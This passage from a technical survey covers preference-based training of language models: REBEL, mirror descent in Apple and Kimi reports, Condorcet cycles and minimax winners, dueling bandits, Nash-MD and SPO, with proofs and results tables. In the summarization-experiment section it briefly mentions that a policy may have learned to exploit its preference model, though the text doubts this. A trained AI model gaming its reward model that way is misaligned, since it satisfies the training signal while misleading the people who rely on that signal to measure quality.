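REBEL's lead over PPO is about three points for the two smaller models. It also moved further from the fine-tuned model than PPO did (a KL divergence of 32.6 against 29.3 at the smallest size), which may explain part of the lead. At 6.9 billion parameters, the lead is half a point, less than the variation between REBEL's training runs. The PPO and RLOO figures at that size also come from other papers. These results suggest that REBEL matched PPO with a simpler algorithm. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it also ran faster and used less memory than PPO and four-response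 RLOO.

A test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct paired the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. One round raised the model's length-controlled win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.9% to 48.3%, while DPO on the same data reached 44.9%. A second round raised it only to 50.0%, and a third lowered it to 49.7%. On the harder benchmark Arena-Hard, the score rose from 22.3 to 34.5 after the first round, then fell to 30.4 after the second and 30.0 after the third. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the prompts. Nearly all the benefit came from one large step, so this test gives little support to the theory of many small steps.

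Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, reuse the regression to train against the worst distribution of preference data within a set distance of the recorded one, in case future users differ from the original raters. With linear rewards and sufficiently varied data, they prove that the squared error in the policy's $d$ parameters falls like $d/n$ with $n$ comparisons, the same rate as without the adversarial choice of distribution. Other methods replace the reward in the regression with a win rate against an opponent.

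### Mirror descent in laboratories' reports

Some developers explicitly describe their training update as mirror descent. Apple's 2024 report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* presents MDLOO, short for mirror descent with leave-one-out estimation. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the average reward of the others. A KL penalty, used instead of PPO's clipping, limits how far the policy moves in each iteration. A second KL penalty, built into the reward, keeps the policy near the supervised model. Apple found the method more effective than PPO in its setting.

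In *Kimi k1.5*, Moonshot's Kimi Team (2025) trained a reasoning model with a variant of online policy mirror descent. Each iteration takes the current model as the reference and fits the closed form by squared loss, much as REBEL does. REBEL cancels the normalizing constant with a second response, whereas the Kimi Team estimated it from a group of sampled responses and found that using their average reward worked well. The team also reset the optimizer at each iteration because a new reference changes the objective.

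The average reward is close to the true constant only when the KL penalty is strong. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers to a problem are correct, that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that the KL penalty coefficient is 0.1. The exact mirror descent step would raise the share of correct answers to 99.96%. With the average reward as the constant, no probability distribution can satisfy the regression exactly, and the best fit raises the share to only about 75%. Huang and colleagues show that using the average reward amounts to adding a penalty on the squared KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) likewise finds that this approximation makes updates more conservative, especially while the model solves few problems. The more conservative updates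 stabilize training on answers from an older version of the model. Xu, Lu and colleagues see the reuse of such answers as the method's main advantage, since generating answers takes most of the training time.

According to Huang and colleagues, Kimi K2 still used the average-reward version later in 2025, and two training methods from 2026, OAPL and KARL, use the same kind of loss with an estimated normalizing constant. They also note that DeepSeek's training resembles mirror descent in that it periodically resets the reference policy, though it uses a clipped objective. These reports show that the update works at scale, but they are weaker evidence of how much it contributes, because the finished models also depend on data, reward design and many other choices.

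A mirror descent update is a move in a game only when the payoff depends on another player's strategy, for example when a response earns its reward by beating an opponent's response. In *Kimi k1.5*, the reward depends on whether an answer is correct, and no other player influences it. Apple's reward comes from a Bradley–Terry model of human comparisons. As new comparisons arrive, Apple refits that model to predict the raters' judgments, not to lower the policy's score. Both laboratories are maximizing a reward, so the guarantee for a fixed objective applies.

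## Pairwise comparisons as a game before language models (1965–2023)

No single score per response can reproduce preferences that form a cycle. A group's preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose three voters rank three options as $xyz$, $yzx$ and $zxy$. Two of the three prefer $x$ to $y$, two prefer $y$ to $z$, and two prefer $z$ to $x$, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet published this discovery in 1785.

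Monjardet (2005), in *Social Choice Theory and the "Centre de Mathématique Sociale"*, reports how often such cycles occur if every ranking is equally likely. With three options, they occur 5.6% of the time for three voters, and the rate approaches 8.8% as the number of voters grows. With six options and three voters the rate is 49%, and with nine options and 25 voters it is about 96%. Real voters agree more than random rankings do, and a cycle among unpopular options is harmless if some other option beats them all. Still, cycles become much more common as the number of options grows, and a language model has very many possible responses.

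### The minimax winner

One remedy is to choose by lottery. Let $M(x,y)=2\Pr(x\succ y)-1$ be the margin by which $x$ beats $y$. It lies between −1 and 1, and $M(y,x)=-M(x,y)$. A minimax winner is a probability distribution $p$ over the options such that

$$\sum_x p(x)\,M(x,y)\ge 0\quad\text{for every option }y.$$

An option drawn from $p$ therefore wins at least half the time against any fixed opponent, and so also against an opponent drawn from any other distribution.

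Germain Kreweras proposed a version in 1965 that considers only which option wins each majority vote. In *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, Fishburn (1984) developed the idea into a full procedure for choosing a winner from ballots. The version now credited to Fishburn also uses the sizes of the majorities. Suppose 60% of voters prefer $x$ to $y$, 60% prefer $y$ to $z$, and 70% prefer $z$ to $x$. Kreweras's version gives each option a probability of 1/3. Fishburn's version uses the margins of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and gives probabilities of 1/4 for $x$, 1/2 for $y$ and 1/4 for $z$. Social choice theorists call the result a maximal lottery. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) named it the von Neumann winner, because its existence follows from von Neumann's theorem.

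To prove that a minimax winner exists, let one player pick a distribution $p$ and another pick a distribution $q$, and let the first receive $p^\top Mq$ from the second. The value of this game is $v=\max_p\min_q p^\top Mq$, which by von Neumann's minimax theorem also equals $\min_q\max_p p^\top Mq$. Since $p^\top Mq=-q^\top Mp$, the second expression equals $-\max_q\min_p q^\top Mp$, which is $-v$, so $v=0$. A distribution $p$ that attains the maximum therefore guarantees its player at least zero against every $q$, which is the definition of a minimax winner.

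A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option. If there is one, say $a$, then always choosing $a$ is the only minimax winner. Any other distribution sometimes picks an option that loses to $a$ and never picks one that beats it, so it loses to $a$ on average. The lottery therefore involves chance only when no option beats all the others, as can happen when options tie.

### Four options and a near-copy

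*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) compares the minimax winner with the option that has the highest average win rate. In the paper's example, $a$ beats $b$ and $c$, $b$ beats $c$, $c$ beats $d$, and $d$ beats $a$ and $b$. The table gives the margins, where 1 means a certain win.

| | Against $a$ | Against $b$ | Against $c$ | Against $d$ | Sum |
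|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| $b$ | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| $c$ | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| $d$ | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| $a$, $c$ or $d$, each with probability 1/3 | 0 | +1/3 | 0 | 0 | |

The average-win rule ties $a$ with $d$, even though $d$ always beats $a$ and $c$ always beats $d$. The even lottery over $a$, $c$ and $d$ never loses on average.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair also gives $a$ and $d$ the same score, $\ln 3\approx1.1$ above $b$ and $c$. It predicts that $d$ beats $c$ 75% of the time, but $d$ never does. Both $a$ and $d$ maximize this score, so a little noise in the data determines which one a score-maximizing policy always picks.

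Three raters with the rankings $abcd$, $dabc$ and $cdab$ would produce this pattern if the majority decided each comparison. All three rank $b$ directly after $a$, so $b$ is in effect an inferior copy of $a$. Without $b$, the options $a$, $c$ and $d$ form a simple cycle and tie under the average-win rule. Adding $b$ gives $d$ an extra win and $c$ an extra loss, so the rule excludes $c$, although the comparisons among $a$, $c$ and $d$ have not changed. The minimax winner is the same with or without $b$.

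Dudík and colleagues consider such copies a serious problem for learning, because a large class of policies may contain many that behave identically. The minimax winner's resistance to copies is also part of what singles it out among voting rules. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2016), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that it is the only probabilistic rule that meets two conditions:

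- If two electorates would both accept a lottery, so would the combined electorate.
- If some options are next to each other in every ranking, they share the probability that a single option in their place would receive, in the proportions that a vote among them alone would give.

No rule that selects options without assigning them probabilities meets both conditions. Choosing a random voter and adopting that voter's favorite meets only the first. The original proof used fractions of an electorate. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) extended it to finite numbers of voters under mild additional conditions, and noted that an odd number of voters always yields exactly one maximal lottery.

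### Dueling bandits

Voting theory assumes that the votes have already been collected. A search company that wants to choose among $K$ ranking algorithms has to collect them itself, and each comparison may show a user poor results. Yue, Broder and colleagues (2009) formalized this setting in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. In each round, the learner picks two options, called arms, and sees only which one wins. A search engine can interleave the results of two ranking algorithms and count a click as a vote for the algorithm that supplied the clicked result.

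Yue and colleagues assume that the arms have a true order with a best arm $b^*$. If $b_t$ and $b'_t$ are the arms chosen in round $t$, the regret is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^T\Big[\big(\Pr(b^*\succ b_t)-\tfrac12\big)+\big(\Pr(b^*\succ b'_t)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

Regret measures how many users would have preferred the best arm, $b^*$, to the ones they saw. The learner incurs no regret only if it picks $b^*$ for both sides of the duel.

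Their algorithm keeps one arm as the current candidate and compares it with all the remaining arms in turn. It drops any arm that the candidate beats with high confidence. If an arm beats the candidate with high confidence, that arm becomes the new candidate. When one arm is left, the learner uses it for the rest of the $T$ rounds. With a further pruning step, the expected regret is of order

$$\frac{K\ln T}{\Delta},$$

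where $\Delta$ is the best arm's probability of beating the second-best arm, minus ½. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Telling two arms apart takes about $1/\Delta^2$ duels, but each mistaken choice costs only about $\Delta$, which is why the bound contains $1/\Delta$.

The guarantee requires that the arms have an order and that, if $b_1$ is better than $b_2$ and $b_2$ is better than $b_3$, $b_1$ beats $b_3$ by at least the larger of those two margins. Yue and Joachims (2011), in *Beat the Mean Bandit*, relaxed the condition on margins but still assumed that a best arm exists. Dudík and colleagues tested that assumption on rankers drawn from a set of 136, using simulated clicks from users reading about a broad topic. The chance that one ranker beat all the others fell rapidly as the number of rankers grew. Even so, no minimax winner in more than a million sampled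 preference matrices used more than five rankers, and the vast majority used one or three.

### Adding context

The best ranker may also depend on the query. In the contextual version by Dudík and colleagues, each round brings a context $x_t$, such as a description of the user, and a hidden matrix of margins $M_t$. The learner sees $x_t$, picks two actions $a_t$ and $b_t$, and observes the winner. A policy $\pi$ maps contexts to actions, and the learner competes with the best policy in a class $\Pi$:

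$$\text{Regret}=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[M_t(\pi(x_t),a_t)+M_t(\pi(x_t),b_t)\Big].$$

This definition measures by how much a single policy could have beaten the learner's actions, and it does not require a best arm to exist. The goal is a minimax winner, a distribution over $\Pi$ that wins at least half its duels against any policy in $\Pi$.

Their first algorithm follows a suggestion called sparring by Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*. Two copies of a no-regret learner, Exp4.P, each choose one side of the duel. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1. Adding the two copies' regret bounds, as in the proof that low regret leads to equilibrium, shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret is at most of order

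$$\sqrt{KT\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}.$$

The average of one copy's distributions over $m$ rounds is a minimax winner up to an error of order $\sqrt{K\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/m}$.

The bound again depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm, but the algorithm stores a weight for every policy. If it takes 100 bits to specify a policy, the logarithm is about 69 and there are about $10^{30}$ weights to store. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of actions $K$, because each duel tests only two actions. That is acceptable for ten rankers but hopeless for $10^{470}$ possible responses, unless the learner can generalize from one response to another.

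To avoid storing the weights, Dudík and colleagues first collect duels between random pairs of actions, then solve the resulting game offline. They assume a classification routine that finds the policy with the lowest total cost on a list of examples. Their two offline algorithms call this routine repeatedly and need on the order of $(K^2/\epsilon^2)\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)$ random duels. One algorithm needs on the order of $K^8/\epsilon^4$ calls. For ten actions and an error of 0.1, that is $10^{12}$ calls before constants, and the final mixture may contain that many policies. This is a worst-case bound, but it is so large that the method's polynomial running time means little in practice.

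### From trajectories to a two-player Markov game

Bandit methods treat each choice separately. When a task takes many steps, a judge compares whole trajectories, and the learner must also explore. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) asked in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* whether existing reinforcement learning algorithms could solve this problem.

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can mostly learn from pairwise comparisons when the judgments come from a hidden reward. Wang and colleagues place an interface between the judge and such an algorithm. The interface keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons so far and queries the judge only when these functions differ on a new trajectory. The algorithm needs no extra interaction with the environment if the function from reward differences to win probabilities is known and steep enough everywhere.

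They show why this condition matters with an example in which one action leads to the best or the worst of three outcomes, each half the time, and another always leads to the middle one. If the better outcome wins every comparison, the comparisons show the order of the outcomes but not how much better one is than another, so they can't establish which action has the higher expected reward. The two actions tie in the preference game. If the first action led to the best outcome 60% of the time, it would be the minimax winner, even if the worst outcome were a disaster. The minimax winner is therefore certain to maximize a hidden reward only if the environment adds no randomness of its own, as when a language model appends tokens to a text.

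For preferences without a hidden reward, Wang and colleagues construct a Markov game, which extends the Markov decision process to several players. Each player acts in a separate copy of the environment and can neither affect nor observe the other's copy. At the end, the first player receives $\Pr(\tau\succ\tau')$, the probability that its trajectory $\tau$ is preferred to the second player's trajectory $\tau'$, and the second player tries to minimize this probability. Each player's policy in an equilibrium of this game is a minimax winner for the original problem. The players must not observe each other, because a policy that learns to respond to an opponent is useless when it must act alone. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player who could see the opponent's hand would learn to respond to it.

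If the judge looks only at the final state, such as a kitchen after a robot has cleaned it, the players can learn independently. Given the opponent's final state, the probability of winning is an ordinary reward on the player's own final state. This reward changes in every episode, so each player runs a no-regret algorithm designed for changing rewards and unknown transitions. After each episode, the judge makes one comparison, and the winner receives 1 and the loser 0. The number of episodes needed for a duality gap of $\epsilon$ is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

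$$\frac{|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|H^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

when there are $|\mathcal S|$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions. The computation is efficient in these quantities. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and a gap of 0.1, the formula gives $10^{10}$ episodes before constants, with a comparison in each.

A second result replaces the table of states with $d$ features in which transitions and rewards are linear. It is also computationally efficient, but its bound grows like $d^7H^{14}/\epsilon^7$, so doubling the horizon $H$ multiplies it by about 16,000. A language model meets the final-state condition because its state contains the whole text. But there are far too many possible texts for the first bound to be useful, and the second result requires a linear structure that nobody has established for language.

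When the judgment depends on the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues keep all models of the environment and of the judge that fit the data well, and explore optimistically among them. The number of samples needed grows like $1/\epsilon^2$ for many classes of problem, but searching through the remaining models can still be slow.

### Two opponents and many policies

Wang and colleagues' theorems support their conclusion that learning from preferences may be no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. In practice, researchers mostly applied the two-player methods to bandit problems. Swamy and colleagues point to two reasons: training two neural networks against each other is unstable, and holding two large models takes a lot of memory.

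The guarantees also cover only a mixture of many policies, so a developer would have to store all of them or train another network to imitate the mixture. In principle, a single policy can give each trajectory the same probability as the mixture does, but a neural network of fixed size may be unable to represent that policy.

Wang and colleagues left open whether an ordinary single-player problem could replace the game. Later work used the symmetry that makes the game's value zero to let one learner play both sides, although its reward still changes as it learns.

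## Nash-MD and single-player self-play (2023–2024)

Two papers, from December 2023 and January 2024, removed the second player from the preference game. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) trained a language model against a blend of itself and the reference policy, and proved that the last iterate of an idealized version of the method converges. In the paper that compares the minimax winner with the average-win rule, Swamy and colleagues trained a policy against itself and proved that the average of its versions converges.

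### A preference model in place of a reward model

Munos and colleagues begin by training a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that a random rater prefers the first. They start from a language model prompted to act as an expert rater, turn one of its output scores into a probability, and fit the model to human comparisons by supervised learning. The theory assumes that swapping the two responses turns a probability $p$ into $1-p$, but a network that processes the responses in order does not guarantee this.

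"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" used 92,820 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Its three-billion-parameter preference model agreed with the raters on about 78% of test comparisons, and a reward model of the same size agreed on about 76%. The gain in accuracy is small, so the argument for preference models depends mostly on what happens when groups of raters disagree.

Munos and colleagues illustrate this with three answers and three types of rater. Each type has one firm preference and chooses at random between any other two answers. Type 1 makes up a share $1/3-\epsilon$ of the raters, and the other two make up $1/3+\epsilon/2$ each. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the example looks like this:

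| Type of rater | Share | Firm preference | Result over all raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% | $y_2$ over $y_1$ | $y_2$ wins 61.7% |
| 2 | 38.3% | $y_1$ over $y_3$ | $y_1$ wins 69.2% |
| 3 | 38.3% | $y_3$ over $y_2$ | $y_3$ wins 69.2% |

The overall preferences form a cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ scores of about 0.1, −0.1 and 0. A policy that maximizes this score always answers $y_1$, although $y_2$ beats $y_1$. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, which works out to $(0.383, 0.383, 0.233)$. It wins exactly half the time against each of the three answers.

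The equilibrium also changes smoothly with the mix of raters. If $\epsilon$ goes from slightly positive to slightly negative, the score-maximizing policy jumps from always answering $y_1$ to always answering $y_2$, while the equilibrium hardly changes.

A KL penalty would make the score-maximizing policy randomize among responses, but not with the equilibrium probabilities. With a uniform reference policy, $y_2$ gets the lowest probability at any penalty strength because it has the lowest score, whereas the equilibrium gives it the same probability as $y_1$. Swamy and colleagues use a similar three-option cycle to prove that neither the reward-model pipeline nor DPO is guaranteed to find the minimax winner.

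Munos and colleagues consider the equilibrium better aligned with the diversity of raters. It spreads probability across the answers, but not in proportion to the size of each group. Type 3 makes up 38.3% of the raters, but $y_3$, the only answer they ever firmly prefer, gets 23.3%. Type 1 makes up 23.3% of the raters, and the corresponding answer, $y_2$, gets 38.3%.

A reward model also depends on which responses the raters compared. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate against the distribution that supplied the training pairs. In the example, if $y_3$ made up only 10% of the sampled answers and the other two 45% each, $y_2$ would get the top score instead of $y_1$. If the equilibrium policy supplied the pairs, every answer would win half the time and all three scores would be equal. A preference model trained on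 unlimited data would give the same probabilities in all these cases, though with limited data it too is less accurate for responses that rarely appear in training.

The policy with the highest expected reward can also differ from the one with the highest win rate, even when a Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly. Suppose three responses have scores 0, $\ln 9$ and $\ln 2$, and the policy must choose the first response twice as often as the second. The highest expected score is 0.73, which comes from mixing the first response with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. Always picking the third response gives an expected score of 0.69, but it beats that mixture 50.5% of the time. Munos and colleagues note that a KL penalty can act as a soft constraint of this kind.

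### The regularized game and its unique equilibrium

The preference model is most reliable for responses like those in its training data, so Munos and colleagues charge both players for moving away from the reference policy. Writing $\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')$ for the probability that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$, the first player's payoff is

$$\mathcal P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

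The coefficient $\tau$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy and is the same as $\beta$ in the reward-model pipeline. The game is still symmetric, so two identical policies each get a payoff of ½.

The penalty makes the equilibrium unique. Suppose two different policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ were both equilibrium strategies. Each would get at least ½ against any opponent, so no opponent could get more than ½ against either. But the payoff is strictly concave in the first player's policy, so an even mixture of $\pi$ and $\pi'$ would get more than ½ against $\pi'$, a contradiction.

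At the equilibrium $\pi^*_\tau$, each player's policy is the best response to an identical opponent. The closed form from mirror descent therefore gives

$$\pi^*_\tau(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\mathcal P(y\succ\pi^*_\tau)/\tau}.$$

The policy appears on both sides of this equation, so the equation describes the solution but doesn't give it directly. In the three-rater example, with a uniform reference and $\tau=0.1$, the solution is about $(0.403, 0.313, 0.284)$. The penalty moves the equilibrium noticeably toward the reference. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) calls this solution the quantal response equilibrium, its name in game theory.

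### Nash-MD step by step

Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, computes this equilibrium by repeating three steps with a step size $\eta_t$:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference to form an opponent, $\tilde\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta_t\tau}$.
2. Compute each response's probability of beating this opponent, $\mathcal P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)$.
3. Take a Hedge step that starts from the opponent, $\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta_t\mathcal P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}$.

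The blend is a geometric mixture, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. If the current policy in the three-rater example is $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$, with $\tau=0.1$ and $\eta_t=1$, the opponent is $(0.573, 0.213, 0.213)$. The three answers beat this opponent with probabilities 0.516, 0.526 and 0.431, so the next policy is $(0.582, 0.219, 0.199)$.

Ordinary online mirror descent on the regularized game also starts its step from $\tilde\pi_t$, because that is how the KL penalty enters the update, but it computes win probabilities against the current policy $\pi_t$. In the example, it would give $(0.582, 0.220, 0.198)$, almost the same result. Nash-MD's choice of opponent, however, leads to a much simpler convergence proof.

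The proof tracks the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy. The standard analysis of a Hedge step gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1})\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\tilde\pi_t)+\eta_t\big(\tfrac12-\mathcal P(\pi^*_\tau\succ\tilde\pi_t)\big)+2\eta_t^2,$$

and the definition of the geometric mixture gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\tilde\pi_t)\le(1-\eta_t\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t)+\eta_t\tau\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi_t\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

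When we combine the two, the distances to the reference and the win probability add up to $\eta_t\big(\tfrac12-\mathcal P_\tau(\pi^*_\tau\succ\tilde\pi_t)\big)$. This is never positive, because the equilibrium gets at least ½ against any opponent. What remains is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1})\le(1-\eta_t\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t)+2\eta_t^2.$$

The terms fit together only because the opponent is $\tilde\pi_t$, whose distance to the reference appears in the second inequality. With $\eta_t=2/(\tau(t+2))$, induction gives the bound for the last iterate:

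$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_T)\le\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

For $\tau=0.1$, the divergence falls below 0.1 after 7,999 steps, regardless of the number of possible responses. Under this schedule, the first opponent is the reference, and the reference's weight in the mixture then falls roughly as $2/t$.

For ordinary mirror descent, the regret argument shows only that the average policy converges, at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. Munos and colleagues note that Shani and colleagues (2024) proved last-iterate convergence for the same update, but at a speed that depends on the smallest probability the reference gives to any response, which is extremely small for a language model. Nash-MD avoids both problems, and a developer needs to store only the current policy and the reference. Its proof assumes exact updates over a full table of responses. Later work, including *Proximal Point Nash Learning from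 Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025), studies convergence when a network represents the policy.

### Approximations for language models

Sampling from the geometric mixture of the two language models is difficult because normalizing it requires summing over every possible response. Munos and colleagues instead mix the two models' scores for each next token and sample one token at a time.

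Mixing the models token by token gives a different distribution from mixing them over whole responses. Suppose both models start a response with A or B, each half the time. After A, they give the same probabilities for the next token. After B, one model gives C probability 0.99 and D probability 0.01, and the other does the reverse. An even geometric mixture over whole responses begins with B only 17% of the time, because neither continuation of B is likely under both models. The token-by-token mixture still begins with B half the time, because the probabilities of later tokens don't affect the first. Munos and colleagues left the effect of this difference to future work.

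The training algorithm, Nash-MD-PG, also replaces the exact update with a policy gradient. For each prompt, the current policy writes $y$ and the mixed opponent writes $y'$. The weights then move in the direction

$$\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big(\mathcal P(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big).$$

This makes $y$ more likely if it beats $y'$ by enough to outweigh the penalty for departing from the reference. The reference's weight in the opponent becomes a constant that the developer chooses separately from $\tau$. A weight of 0 gives pure self-play, and a weight of 1 trains the policy to beat the fixed reference.

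### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues trained summarizers from the same supervised model, which also served as the reference. They compared policies trained with eight values of the mixture weight with a policy trained on a reward model. Every model trained for 10,000 steps. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model than the preference model used in training, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of models. The figures are win rates in percent, with a sampling error of at most 2.3 points.

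| Reference's weight in the opponent | Against the supervised model | Against the reward-trained model | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| 0.125 | 98.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| 0.25 | 98.9 | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| 0.375 | 98.7 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| 0.5 | 98.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.625 | 98.2 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| 0.75 | 96.5 | 28.4 | 31.0 |
| 1 (fixed reference) | 94.3 | 14.8 | 21.1 |

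The model with a weight of 0.125 beat every other model in the comparison. Large weights clearly hurt performance. The order among small weights is less certain, because results dip at 0.25 and recover at 0.375, and the sampling error does not include differences between training runs. Munos and colleagues also tried an opponent whose parameters were a moving average of the policy's past parameters, but none of the four resulting models clearly beat the reward-trained one.

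They suspect that the policy trained against the fixed reference learned to exploit the preference model. This could explain a low score from PaLM 2, but the policy also scored lowest of all the trained models on the quantity it was trained to maximize, with 93.3% against the supervised model. A simpler explanation is that an opponent that almost always loses provides little information about which summaries are best.

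Munos and colleagues emphasize that the comparison with reward-based training is not like for like. The game-based methods learned from a preference model and the reward-based method from a reward model, and the quality of these models affects the result. The researchers did not tune each game-based method separately, and they present the experiment as a demonstration that the approach can work, without claiming that it is superior. The result also depends on the judge, since self-play beat the reward-trained model 74% of the time under the regularized preference from training, but PaLM 2 preferred it only 49% of the time.

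The convergence theorem also explains little about these runs. They used $\tau=0.008$, for which the theorem bounds the KL divergence between the policy and the equilibrium by 12.5 after 10,000 exact steps. The corresponding bound for the reference policy is $1/(2\tau)=62.5$. The theorem therefore guarantees some progress, but the final policy could still be far from equilibrium, even without the approximations used in the runs.

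### One learner can play both sides

Swamy and colleagues keep the original game, without a penalty, and ask whether it needs a second learner. The sparring method for dueling bandits ran two copies of a no-regret algorithm against each other. If the copies start with the same strategy and share any random numbers they use, the symmetry of the game gives them the same losses, so they make the same update. By induction, they stay identical in every round, so one of them is redundant.

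A short calculation shows what the remaining learner achieves. Let $M(p,q)$ be the average margin by which strategy $p$ beats strategy $q$. In round $t$ the learner plays $p_t$, and its loss function is $\ell_t(p)=-M(p,p_t)$. Since $M(p,q)=-M(q,p)$, a strategy's margin against itself is zero, so the learner's own loss is zero in every round. Its regret is therefore

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\max_p\sum_{t=1}^T M(p,p_t)=T\max_p M(p,\bar p),$$

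where $\bar p$ is the average strategy. No opponent can beat $\bar p$ by a margin of more than $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$. The duality gap when both players use $\bar p$ is

$$\max_p M(p,\bar p)-\min_q M(\bar p,q)=2\max_p M(p,\bar p)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T},$$

so $\bar p$ is a $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$-approximate minimax winner. The result holds for any no-regret algorithm. Using one learner does not reduce the number of rounds, but the developer trains and stores one model instead of two.

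For tasks with many steps, the theoretical algorithm runs a Hedge learner at every possible history, because the judge may care about the whole trajectory. With horizon $H$ and $|\mathcal A|$ actions, the gap after $T$ rounds is at most $8H\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal A|/T}$. For a language model that treats each response as one action, the update becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta\,\mathcal P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)}.$$

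Nash-MD reduces to the same formula when $\tau=0$. Its last-iterate guarantee therefore comes from the KL penalty, which also biases the solution toward the reference policy. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) also contrasts the average-iterate guarantee for self-play with the last-iterate guarantee for Nash-MD.

### A faster rate when one policy is clearly best

If a single policy beats all the others, a method designed for cycles might seem wasteful. Swamy and colleagues show that self-play can then converge faster. Suppose one policy beats every other by a margin of at least $\Delta$, and no two of the others are separated by more than $\Delta$. With Hedge and $|\Pi|$ policies, the gap is then of order

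$$\frac{|\Pi|\ln T}{\Delta T}.$$

The learner is its own opponent, so as it plays the best policy more often, the other policies face that policy more often and lose. Their probabilities fall exponentially, and total regret grows only like $\ln T$. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million shrinks the bound on average regret by a factor of about 67, compared with 10 for the usual $1/\sqrt T$ rate.

The condition is stricter than requiring that a hidden reward exists. It holds if the better option always wins, since every margin is then 1. It fails for four responses with Bradley–Terry scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, where the best response beats the second by a margin of 0.46 but the second beats the last by 0.76. The bound also grows linearly, rather than logarithmically, with the number of policies, so it is useful for small sets of options but gives little information about language models.

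### Win rate as a reward

The practical algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), needs only a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning. It keeps a queue of recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100. Each new trajectory's reward is the average margin by which it beats those in the queue, and it then replaces the oldest one. SPO divides this reward equally among the trajectory's steps. The total stays the same, so the division does not affect which policies are best. Any standard method, such as PPO, can then update the policy. At the end of training, the developer keeps the version of the policy that does best in validation.

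Responses to different prompts are not comparable, so a queue does not work for language models. Instead, the policy must generate at least two responses to each prompt, and each response's reward is its average result against the others. Four responses require six comparisons, while a reward model would need only four evaluations. If human judges supply the comparisons, the developer can keep the policy fixed while collecting a batch of labels. The guarantee still holds if the batches are small relative to $\sqrt T$.

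SPO's reward resembles that of a reward model retrained continually on the policy's own output. Munos and colleagues' result on Bradley–Terry fits implies that such a model would rank responses by their win rates against the current policy, as SPO does. Swamy and colleagues therefore suggest that reward-based training with frequent enough updates might also find the minimax winner on average. This makes the retrained reward model a strong baseline for SPO.

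### Four kinds of control experiment

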